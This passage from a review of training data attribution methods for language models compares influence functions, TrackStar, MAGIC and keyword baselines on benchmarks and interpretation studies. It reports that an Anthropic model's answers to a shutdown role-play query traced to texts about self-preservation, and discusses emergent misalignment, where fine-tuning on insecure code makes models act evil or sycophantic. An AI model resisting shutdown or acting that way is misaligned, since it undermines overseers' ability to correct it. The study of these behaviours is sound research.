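Wang and colleagues report an LDS of around 0.5 across many settings, and often 0.6 after averaging scores over several trained models. The largest gain was on a convolutional image network, where ASTRA with averaging reached 0.6 and EK-FAC influence functions reached 0.25.

TrackStar gives up some accuracy to handle more data. It rescales gradients using the optimiser's record of their typical size, compresses them with random projections, and corrects them with a curvature estimate based on the gradients. It then normalises their length and compares them with the query. The compressed gradients are small enough to keep on disk, so a new query doesn't require another pass through the training data.

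Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, take noisy training steps around the final weights and record how the losses on the training texts and the query vary together. This avoids inverting the curvature matrix. They report that the method predicts the results of retraining as well as the best influence functions do. It needs less compute than EK-FAC for a few queries or for scoring individual tokens, but more for large numbers of queries on whole texts.

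### Bergson and its method guide

The Bergson library, from the research group EleutherAI, includes most of these methods (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, *Bergson*, 2026). A user supplies a model, a training dataset and a query, which can combine several texts. For influence functions, the library estimates the curvature, processes the query gradient and compares it with the gradient of each training text. It can save the training gradients for later queries or discard them after scoring the text. It outputs a score for each text or token, and can then compute the LDS by retraining. To use MAGIC, the user has to train the model within Bergson, which saves the states needed for the backward pass.

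Some behaviours have no correct text whose loss could be used as the query. A user can instead generate several answers, have another language model rate how strongly each one shows the behaviour, and attribute the ratings to the training data.

Quirke and colleagues advise choosing the method closest to exact unrolling that the budget allows, especially when the order of the top examples matters. When there are many queries to run, they recommend EK-FAC or TrackStar, because the gradients these methods store can be reused. For models such as Llama and Qwen, whose developers release only the final weights, MAGIC and SOURCE can attribute behaviour only to data from the user's own fine-tuning. Kronfluence, the earlier package for EK-FAC, doesn't offer MAGIC or SOURCE.

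### How the methods compare

Quirke and colleagues tested four methods on GPT-2 fine-tuned on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, using 50 queries and 400 retrained models. EleutherAI's *Bergson* page from October 2026 has a leaderboard with more methods, including BM25, a keyword-search formula that doesn't use the model. The leaderboard also uses GPT-2 and WikiText but has a different training setup, so differences between the two LDS columns below don't show that any method improved. The last two columns show how much more the query loss rose after removing the top-ranked 1 percent of examples or tokens than after removing random ones.

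| Method | LDS, June paper | LDS, October leaderboard | Extra loss without top 1% of examples | Extra loss without top 1% of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.983 | 0.931 | 0.100 | 1.375 |
| EK-FAC with ASTRA | – | 0.685 | 0.077 | 1.014 |
| SOURCE | 0.387 | 0.473 | 0.071 | 0.908 |
| EK-FAC | 0.257 | 0.454 | 0.070 | 0.863 |
| TrackStar | 0.184 | 0.276 | 0.045 | 0.492 |
| BM25 | – | 0.220 | 0.062 | 0.677 |
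| Gradient cosine similarity | – | 0.156 | 0.021 | 0.217 |
| Semantic search | – | 0.132 | 0.049 | 0.008 |

MAGIC has by far the highest LDS in both tests. SOURCE clearly beat EK-FAC in the June paper, but their confidence intervals overlap on the leaderboard.

ASTRA outperforms plain EK-FAC, which suggests that errors in the inverse-curvature calculation matter a lot. In 2022, Bae, Ng and colleagues found that solver error was small, but they used LiSSA, which does not make EK-FAC's simplifying assumptions.

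The ranking changes when the test removes the top 1 percent of examples. BM25 scores 0.062, close to EK-FAC's 0.070 and ahead of TrackStar's 0.045, although the uncertainty is large enough that these differences may be partly due to chance. The ranking probably changes because BM25 finds texts that resemble the query but cannot identify harmful ones. This lowers its LDS, which depends on scores across the whole dataset, but matters much less at the top of the list. Removing the top results is the more relevant test for a researcher who reads only those, and on it EK-FAC is only slightly better than a keyword search.

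Removing individual tokens shows the differences between the methods more clearly. Removing the 1 percent of tokens with the highest MAGIC scores raised the query loss by 1.375 more than removing random tokens did. Fine-tuning on all the tokens had lowered the held-out loss by only 0.434, so training on the remaining tokens probably made the model worse at predicting the query.

*DATE-LM*, a benchmark that covers selecting training data, filtering toxic or biased text and tracing facts, likewise found no single best method. Results depended on the design of each task, and simpler baselines were sometimes competitive.

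### Larger models and training from scratch

Most of these tests use small, fine-tuned models because retraining large ones hundreds of times costs too much. Quirke and colleagues instead made a single comparison for a model with 7 billion parameters. They started with a model whose developers had filtered hazardous biological knowledge out of its training data, then fine-tuned it on 130 million tokens, mostly on that subject. They used MAGIC to find the tokens that contributed most to its performance on a biosecurity test.

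Retraining without the highest-scoring 10 percent of tokens raised the test loss by 0.062, while removing a random 10 percent raised it by 0.003. This is good evidence that these tokens mattered as a group. It doesn't show how accurate the rest of the ranking was, or whether a keyword search would have done as well. The result also comes from fine-tuning that changed only small matrices added to the model, known as LoRA adapters.

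Comparisons between methods also depend on how well researchers tune them. EleutherAI warns that influence functions are sensitive to damping in very small models, and that untuned settings can lower the LDS. A low LDS for EK-FAC may therefore be partly due to poorly chosen damping.

Methods that follow the training run can be inaccurate when they assume the wrong optimiser. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, studied a method that assumes plain gradient descent, although most language models are trained with AdamW, which uses momentum and rescales the step for each parameter. They derived a version for AdamW and compared both versions' predictions with the measured effect of leaving one example out of one training step. For GPT-2 at a learning rate of 0.00005, the AdamW version raised the rank correlation from 0.43 to 0.83. For the 1-billion-parameter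 Llama 3.2, it raised the correlation from 0.16 to 0.28 at the highest learning rate they tried, and from 0.33 to 0.67 at the lowest.

Most of the remaining error came from using a linear approximation for each change in the parameters. This error grew with the learning rate and the number of training steps left. Deng and colleagues did not analyse MAGIC, which already differentiates through the actual optimiser but also relies on a linear approximation.

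Training from scratch is harder still, because early pretraining tends not to be smooth. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on a mix of web text and arithmetic, then used MAGIC to trace their ability to solve a new type of problem back to the training data. In a model with 86 million parameters, the gradient grew by 0.4 to 0.5 percent with each step backwards. Over 30,518 steps, even 0.4 percent compounds to a factor of about 10⁵³, more than a standard 32-bit floating-point number can hold, and 45 percent of the scores were unusable. Limiting the gradient's size fixed the overflow, but the LDS was only 0.17 to 0.22, not statistically distinguishable from chance.

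MAGIC worked much better over short stretches of training. In a model with 152 million parameters, Lee and colleagues scored four windows of 100 steps each, from before the model could solve the problems until after it had learned to. The LDS was at least 0.86 in every window and at least 0.99 in three of them. MAGIC's scores cover only the data within each window, so they cannot be used to identify earlier texts that prepared the model to learn the skill.

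Even accurate rankings held only for the training run that produced them. When Lee and colleagues changed the random seed, batch size or optimiser and scored the same blocks of text again, the new ranking had a correlation of at most 0.09 with the original. Patterns across types of data were more stable. Worked examples and simple arithmetic facts, for instance, were consistently overrepresented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks. The model solved none of the 200 test problems when the worked examples were removed during continued training, compared with 148 when the same amount of random data was removed.

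## Do the top-ranked training examples explain the behaviour?

An attribution method can predict the effect of removing training data without showing why the data mattered. To explain a behaviour, a researcher has to read the top-ranked texts and work out what they have in common with the query. Grosse and colleagues did this for queries ranging from simple facts to role-play and compared the results across their four models.

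### What Anthropic found by reading the texts

The top texts for the largest model, which has 52 billion parameters, tended to share a theme with the query, while those for the smallest mostly shared wording. For the shutdown query, all of the smallest model's top 20 texts shared short strings of words with the query but had little or no connection to its meaning. One was an argument that a coalition government had no right to "continue existing". The largest model's top text was a science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer called Hal pleads with its crew to stay. Another of its top texts was about a man close to death in a desert.

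Another query came from a conversation in which the assistant jokingly named Justin Bieber as prime minister of Canada. The smallest model's top 50 texts all contained keywords from the answer, such as "Nickelback". The largest model's top 50 included political satire, fake news articles and parodies. For queries about simple facts, however, even the smallest model's top texts often contained the information needed to answer.

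For role-play queries, including the one about shutdown, the top-ranked texts mostly contained examples or descriptions of similar behaviour. Grosse and colleagues took this as a sign of imitation rather than sophisticated planning. The lack of shared wording is evidence that the largest model wasn't splicing sentences together. But texts about survival could be influential whether the model was imitating characters or had learned a general notion of self-preservation, so we can't tell which from the ranking.

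All of these conclusions come from people reading a filtered list of texts. The team usually left out texts whose influence came from only a handful of tokens, because these often looked irrelevant. The team doesn't know whether such texts reflect errors in the method or real influence. Removing them makes the list look more sensible than the raw ranking.

### What Anthropic measured

Other findings depend on the scores themselves. To study influence across languages, the team took the ten most influential English texts for the shutdown query and for a simple factual query, then translated both queries into Korean and Turkish. In the smallest model, the English texts had almost no influence on the translated queries. Their influence grew with model size, which suggests that larger models transfer more of what they learn between languages, though the test covered only two queries.

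The team also measured how much each layer contributed to influence. On average across 50 queries and the top 500 texts for each, the lower, middle and upper layers of the largest model contributed about equally. But for individual queries, influence on simple facts and memorised quotations came mainly from the upper layers, while influence on mathematics, code and translation came mainly from the middle ones.

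When the team recomputed the scores using only a third of the layers at a time, the top texts from the middle third seemed the most abstract. For a role-play query about superintelligence, the top text from the upper layers was about how companies "survive and thrive", while the top text from the middle layers explained why a machine with a goal would want to preserve itself. The scores are measurements, but calling a text abstract is again a reader's judgement.

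Training texts had a significant influence only when phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the completion. With the order reversed, influence fell to nearly zero. If the prompt is "The capital of France is" and the completion is "Paris", this pattern implies that the training text "Paris is the capital of France" would have little influence, even though it contains the answer. This makes some sense, because language models learn to predict later words from earlier ones, but it was surprising in a model that otherwise seemed to generalise abstractly.

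The scores are also small, which limits how much a short list of texts can explain. A score of 1 means adding another copy of the text would raise the log-probability of the whole completion by 1, making it about 2.7 times as likely. In the largest model, scores above 0.1, which correspond to an increase of about 10 percent, were rare. None of the eight queries plotted had a text scoring above 1. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1 percent of texts accounted for 12 to 52 percent of the total positive influence, depending on the query. Grosse and colleagues concluded that the model had learned these answers from many texts together, so someone who reads the top ten sees only a small part of what supports an answer.

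### Texts that rank highly for another reason

A training text can rank highly because of a feature the researcher isn't asking about. A query about the capital of France has a topic, a sentence pattern and a length, and a training text that shares any of these may make the model's answer more likely. A researcher who finds a sentence about France near the top may assume that the model learned the fact from it, when it ranked highly because of its sentence pattern.

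When a model states a fact, it is easy to check whether the top-ranked texts state it too. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) found in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* that BM25 was better than their own method, TrackStar, at finding texts that state a fact. Sindlinger and colleagues also cite *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2025), which used EK-FAC on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters and found supporting texts in the top 500 in only 30 to 55 percent of cases.

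Neither result shows that the model learned the fact from the texts that state it, so Sindlinger and colleagues designed a more controlled test.

1. Choose a property, such as a grammatical construction or a fact, and find the training sentences that contain it.
2. Train one GPT-2-type model on the whole corpus and another on the corpus without those sentences.
3. Keep only the queries that the first model gets right and the second gets wrong.
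4. Rank training sentences by their influence on the correct answer minus their influence on a wrong one, and count how many of the top ten have the property.

The grammar queries covered four phenomena. In existential "there" sentences, "There are few cars" is correct but "There are all cars" is not. Reflexives such as "himself" have to match the noun they refer to. Negative polarity items are words such as "anymore", which usually need a negation. Wh-islands concern where question words can appear. The fact queries covered relations between two entities, such as a country and its capital, and the model had to get all three phrasings of a fact right.

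The table gives results for the largest training runs, in percent. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time on the grammar queries and almost never on the facts. The "top ten" column gives the result of the best influence method.

| Property | Accuracy, full corpus | Accuracy, sentences removed | Share of top ten with the property | BM25 compared with the best influence method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
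| Existential "there" | 98.1 | 91.3 | up to 86 | Worse |
| Negative polarity items | 86.0 | 54.0 | up to 51 | Worse |
| Wh-islands | 58.7 | 44.5 | up to 51 | About equal |
| Reflexives | 75.0 | 49.9 | 30 | Better (100) |
| Facts, Common Corpus | 18.8 | 15.1 | 35 | Worse |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 20.5 | 17.3 | 26 | Worse |

K-FAC did best on grammar and TrackStar on facts. Plain gradient similarity was consistently the weakest.

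BM25 probably gets a perfect score on reflexives because the correct and incorrect sentences differ only in the reflexive, so subtracting one keyword score from the other picks out sentences that contain the right one. For facts, the same subtraction leaves only the answer, such as "France", and BM25 can't distinguish a sentence that states the fact from one that merely mentions the country. A method can score well on this test by finding texts with the property, whether or not those texts affected the model.

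This task is also easier than the one most people interpreting a model face, because it subtracts the influence on a wrong answer that differs from the correct one only in the property being tested. Nobody has such a wrong answer for the shutdown query. Ranking by influence on the correct answer alone gave fairly similar results for existential "there", wh-islands and facts, but did not work well for negative polarity items and reflexives.

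### Why the other texts were often relevant

Most of the top-ranked sentences without the grammatical property were still related to it. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "The boy hurt himself", because in both a later word refers back to "the boy". A model may also learn part of how negative polarity items work from a sentence with a negation but no "anymore".

The results for facts were less clear. In the Wikipedia model, 66 percent of K-FAC's top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two entities, and 19 percent mentioned both. Some of these single mentions may still influence the prediction, since a model trained on many mentions of "Paris" is more likely to predict it. But 22 percent of the top sentences were fragments with no finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to their normalisation, which gives a single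 mention more weight in a very short text. A small share of the top sentences contained only a matching phrase such as "capital of", or applied it to a different country.

Removing the sentences that support facts lowered accuracy by less than four points on either corpus, partly because the removal was incomplete. Sindlinger and colleagues kept sentences that mentioned only one entity if that entity was very common, and their search may have missed some alternative names. A model can also guess from related facts or from how often an answer appears.

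Gains on some facts also hid losses on others. For example, a model that rarely sees Warsaw is less likely to wrongly name it as the capital of the Czech Republic. On Common Corpus, the model lost 52 of 601 facts, but overall accuracy fell by the equivalent of about 22, so it must have gained around 30 others. Some of the 52 losses may be due to chance, because the two models saw their data in different orders and the study used only one random seed. No particular text would explain those losses, so the test would understate how well the methods work on facts.

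Attribution can give much clearer results with a small training set. In *Small edits, large models* (2026), researchers used MAGIC to rank 236 training documents, including Wikipedia edits by animal-welfare advocates, by their influence on 80 queries about animal welfare. The advocates' edits filled the top ten places with each of five random training orders. Most of these edits had almost no influence on general questions about the same entities, so shared names don't explain the result.

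### Testing the explanation by removing the texts

To test whether texts without a property can still teach it, researchers can remove them and retrain the model. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* does this for 15 grammatical phenomena. The researchers trained five models, each with 67 million parameters, on about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. For each phenomenon, they used influence functions to rank the training sentences by how much they helped the model prefer grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones. They then set aside the sentences that contained the phenomenon and removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5 percent of the corpus.

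They retrained each model from the same starting weights, with the same data order, and tested it on sentence pairs not used in the ranking. For comparison, they removed random sentences of similar length and word frequency. Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing the random ones for all 15 phenomena in all five models. Averaged over the models, the extra drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points across phenomena, with a median of about 12.

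Removing the sentences with the highest BM25 scores lowered accuracy less, so shared vocabulary can't explain the result. The effect was also fairly specific. Removing the evidence for a phenomenon lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points, while removing the evidence for a different phenomenon lowered it by 0.3 points.

The influential sentences often had part of the relevant structure. One phenomenon concerns reflexives whose subject contains a relative clause, as in "patients who can sell some couch didn't investigate themselves". A top-ranked indirect sentence was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which has the reflexive but no relative clause. Across the 11 phenomena where the researchers could measure this, the influential sentences met such structural conditions a median of 4.7 times as often as random ones.

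This is the best evidence so far that texts can be influential without containing what a researcher is looking for. However, it applies to groups of 60,000 sentences, so it doesn't show that any single top-ranked sentence mattered. The largest drops also tended to be on phenomena the models had barely learned, where removing data may only have shifted their preferences for the sentence templates in the test.

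### Filtering out bad behaviour

Other researchers have tested attribution on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code, makes it behave badly in general. In *Mitigating Emergent Misalignment with Data Attribution*, Jaburi, Paulo and colleagues (2025) filtered training data to reduce this effect. Sindlinger and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that EK-FAC and plain gradient comparison often perform equally well in fine-tuning.

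The usual query for an influence function is the loss on a particular answer, which ties the score to the wording of that answer. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, used a concept inside the model instead. They took a direction v in the activations of one layer that represents a trait such as "evil", and measured how strongly the activations a point in that direction. The score is then

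(gradient of v · a)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · (gradient of z)

This formula differs from the ordinary one only in its query part. A high score is meant to identify training examples that change how strongly the trait appears, regardless of their wording.

Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on four datasets containing misaligned opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and mathematical mistakes. Half of each dataset was harmless. They ranked the training examples by influence, removed the most influential ones, retrained, and had another language model rate the retrained model for evil or sycophancy from 0 to 100. They also tried removing the least influential examples, which should make the behaviour worse.

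Removing the top-ranked examples substantially reduced the bad behaviour in every setting. Concept Influence did best on all four datasets in the tests for evil behaviour with the 7-billion-parameter model. It took about as long as an ordinary influence function, roughly 1,170 seconds for 1,000 examples.

Much simpler methods often did as well as ordinary influence functions. The fastest, Vector Filter, only measures how strongly each training example activates the direction v, and took 57 seconds. A slower version, Projection Difference, subtracts the activation for the answer the model would have given anyway. If a training answer scores 5 for evil and the model's own answer to the same prompt scores 4.5, Vector Filter ranks the example highly, but Projection Difference gives it only 0.5 because the model has little left to learn from it.

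Vector Filter's success makes the filtering results harder to interpret, because the method finds examples that the model represents as evil without estimating what training on them would do. When half the examples in a dataset are deliberately bad, recognising the bad ones may be enough to filter it well. Concept-based methods also require a researcher to choose the trait in advance, so they are better suited to tracing a known problem than to discovering why a model gave an unexpected answer.

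### Pooling texts by topic and format

Averages of influence scores may be useful even if single scores are unreliable. In *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) considered single-document scores too noisy to show which parts of a corpus support which abilities. They studied OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters and public training data, and sorted web documents into 576 categories, one for each combination of 24 topics and 24 formats. They used TrackStar to score about 5.7 million documents, up to 10,000 per category, and averaged the scores within each category.

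If the errors in 10,000 scores are independent, the average of those scores will typically have an error 100 times smaller than a single score does. But averaging doesn't remove errors that a whole category shares. If a method scores very short texts too high, for example, it will also score categories full of them too high.

One study compared four benchmarks covering reasoning and factual knowledge in social and scientific subjects. For SocialIQA, which tests reasoning about everyday social situations, the pattern of scores across text categories had a correlation of at most 0.22 with any other benchmark's, while the other three patterns were much more alike. Texts about literature and social life scored as helpful for SocialIQA but harmful for the other benchmarks, which relied more on documentation. The highest-scoring category for SocialIQA was customer support texts about literature,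 which is not an obvious source of social reasoning.

Matlin and colleagues tested the attributions by unlearning, which means training a finished model to forget selected documents. For each topic, they compared forgetting the most influential documents with forgetting random ones. The results clearly support the attributions on only one of the four benchmarks, SocialIQA, where forgetting the influential documents did more damage. The effect was weak for scientific knowledge and not significant for social-science knowledge. For scientific reasoning, forgetting the influential documents did slightly less damage than forgetting random ones. Unlearning is also an imperfect substitute for retraining without the documents, because it changes a model that has already learned from them.

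### Do different methods pick the same texts?

If influence scores captured the one true explanation of a behaviour, different methods should broadly agree. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods from four families, which use gradients, the model's internal states, text embeddings from other models, or shared words. They fine-tuned seven language models on five datasets and used each method to score 1,000 random training documents in each case.

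Methods from different families agreed little. The rank correlation between gradient-based and embedding-based methods was negligible. Schoenegger and Roth also tested how well one method's scores predict which of two documents another method ranks higher, where guessing is right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75 percent only when both methods came from the same family. Between families, it exceeded 65 percent only when word-based methods were compared with embedding-based ones.

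Influence functions and simpler gradient methods did well on this pairwise test, even though their average rank correlation was negligible. Schoenegger and Roth conclude that methods can agree on the relative importance of documents without agreeing on the full ranking. It seems more likely that the methods agree on some queries and give reversed rankings on others, so that the correlations cancel out in the average. Accuracy would still be high, because the test fits a separate prediction rule for each query, and that rule can reverse the order of the scores. An accuracy of 75 percent therefore corresponds to a Kendall rank correlation of either 0.5 or −0.5.

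Reading the documents showed that BM25 often matched repeated prompt templates. Gradient-based and some other methods sometimes grouped refusals of unsafe requests with statements about a model's knowledge cutoff, although the two topics are unrelated. Both are set responses rather than attempts to solve a task, so the grouping may reflect a real pattern in the model's behaviour that a reader looking for shared topics would miss.

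The low agreement between families also matters when researchers use a method that needs less compute to narrow down the candidates for one that needs more. Schoenegger and Roth advise choosing both methods from the same family. This is another reason not to start with a keyword search, which Anthropic's team did at first.
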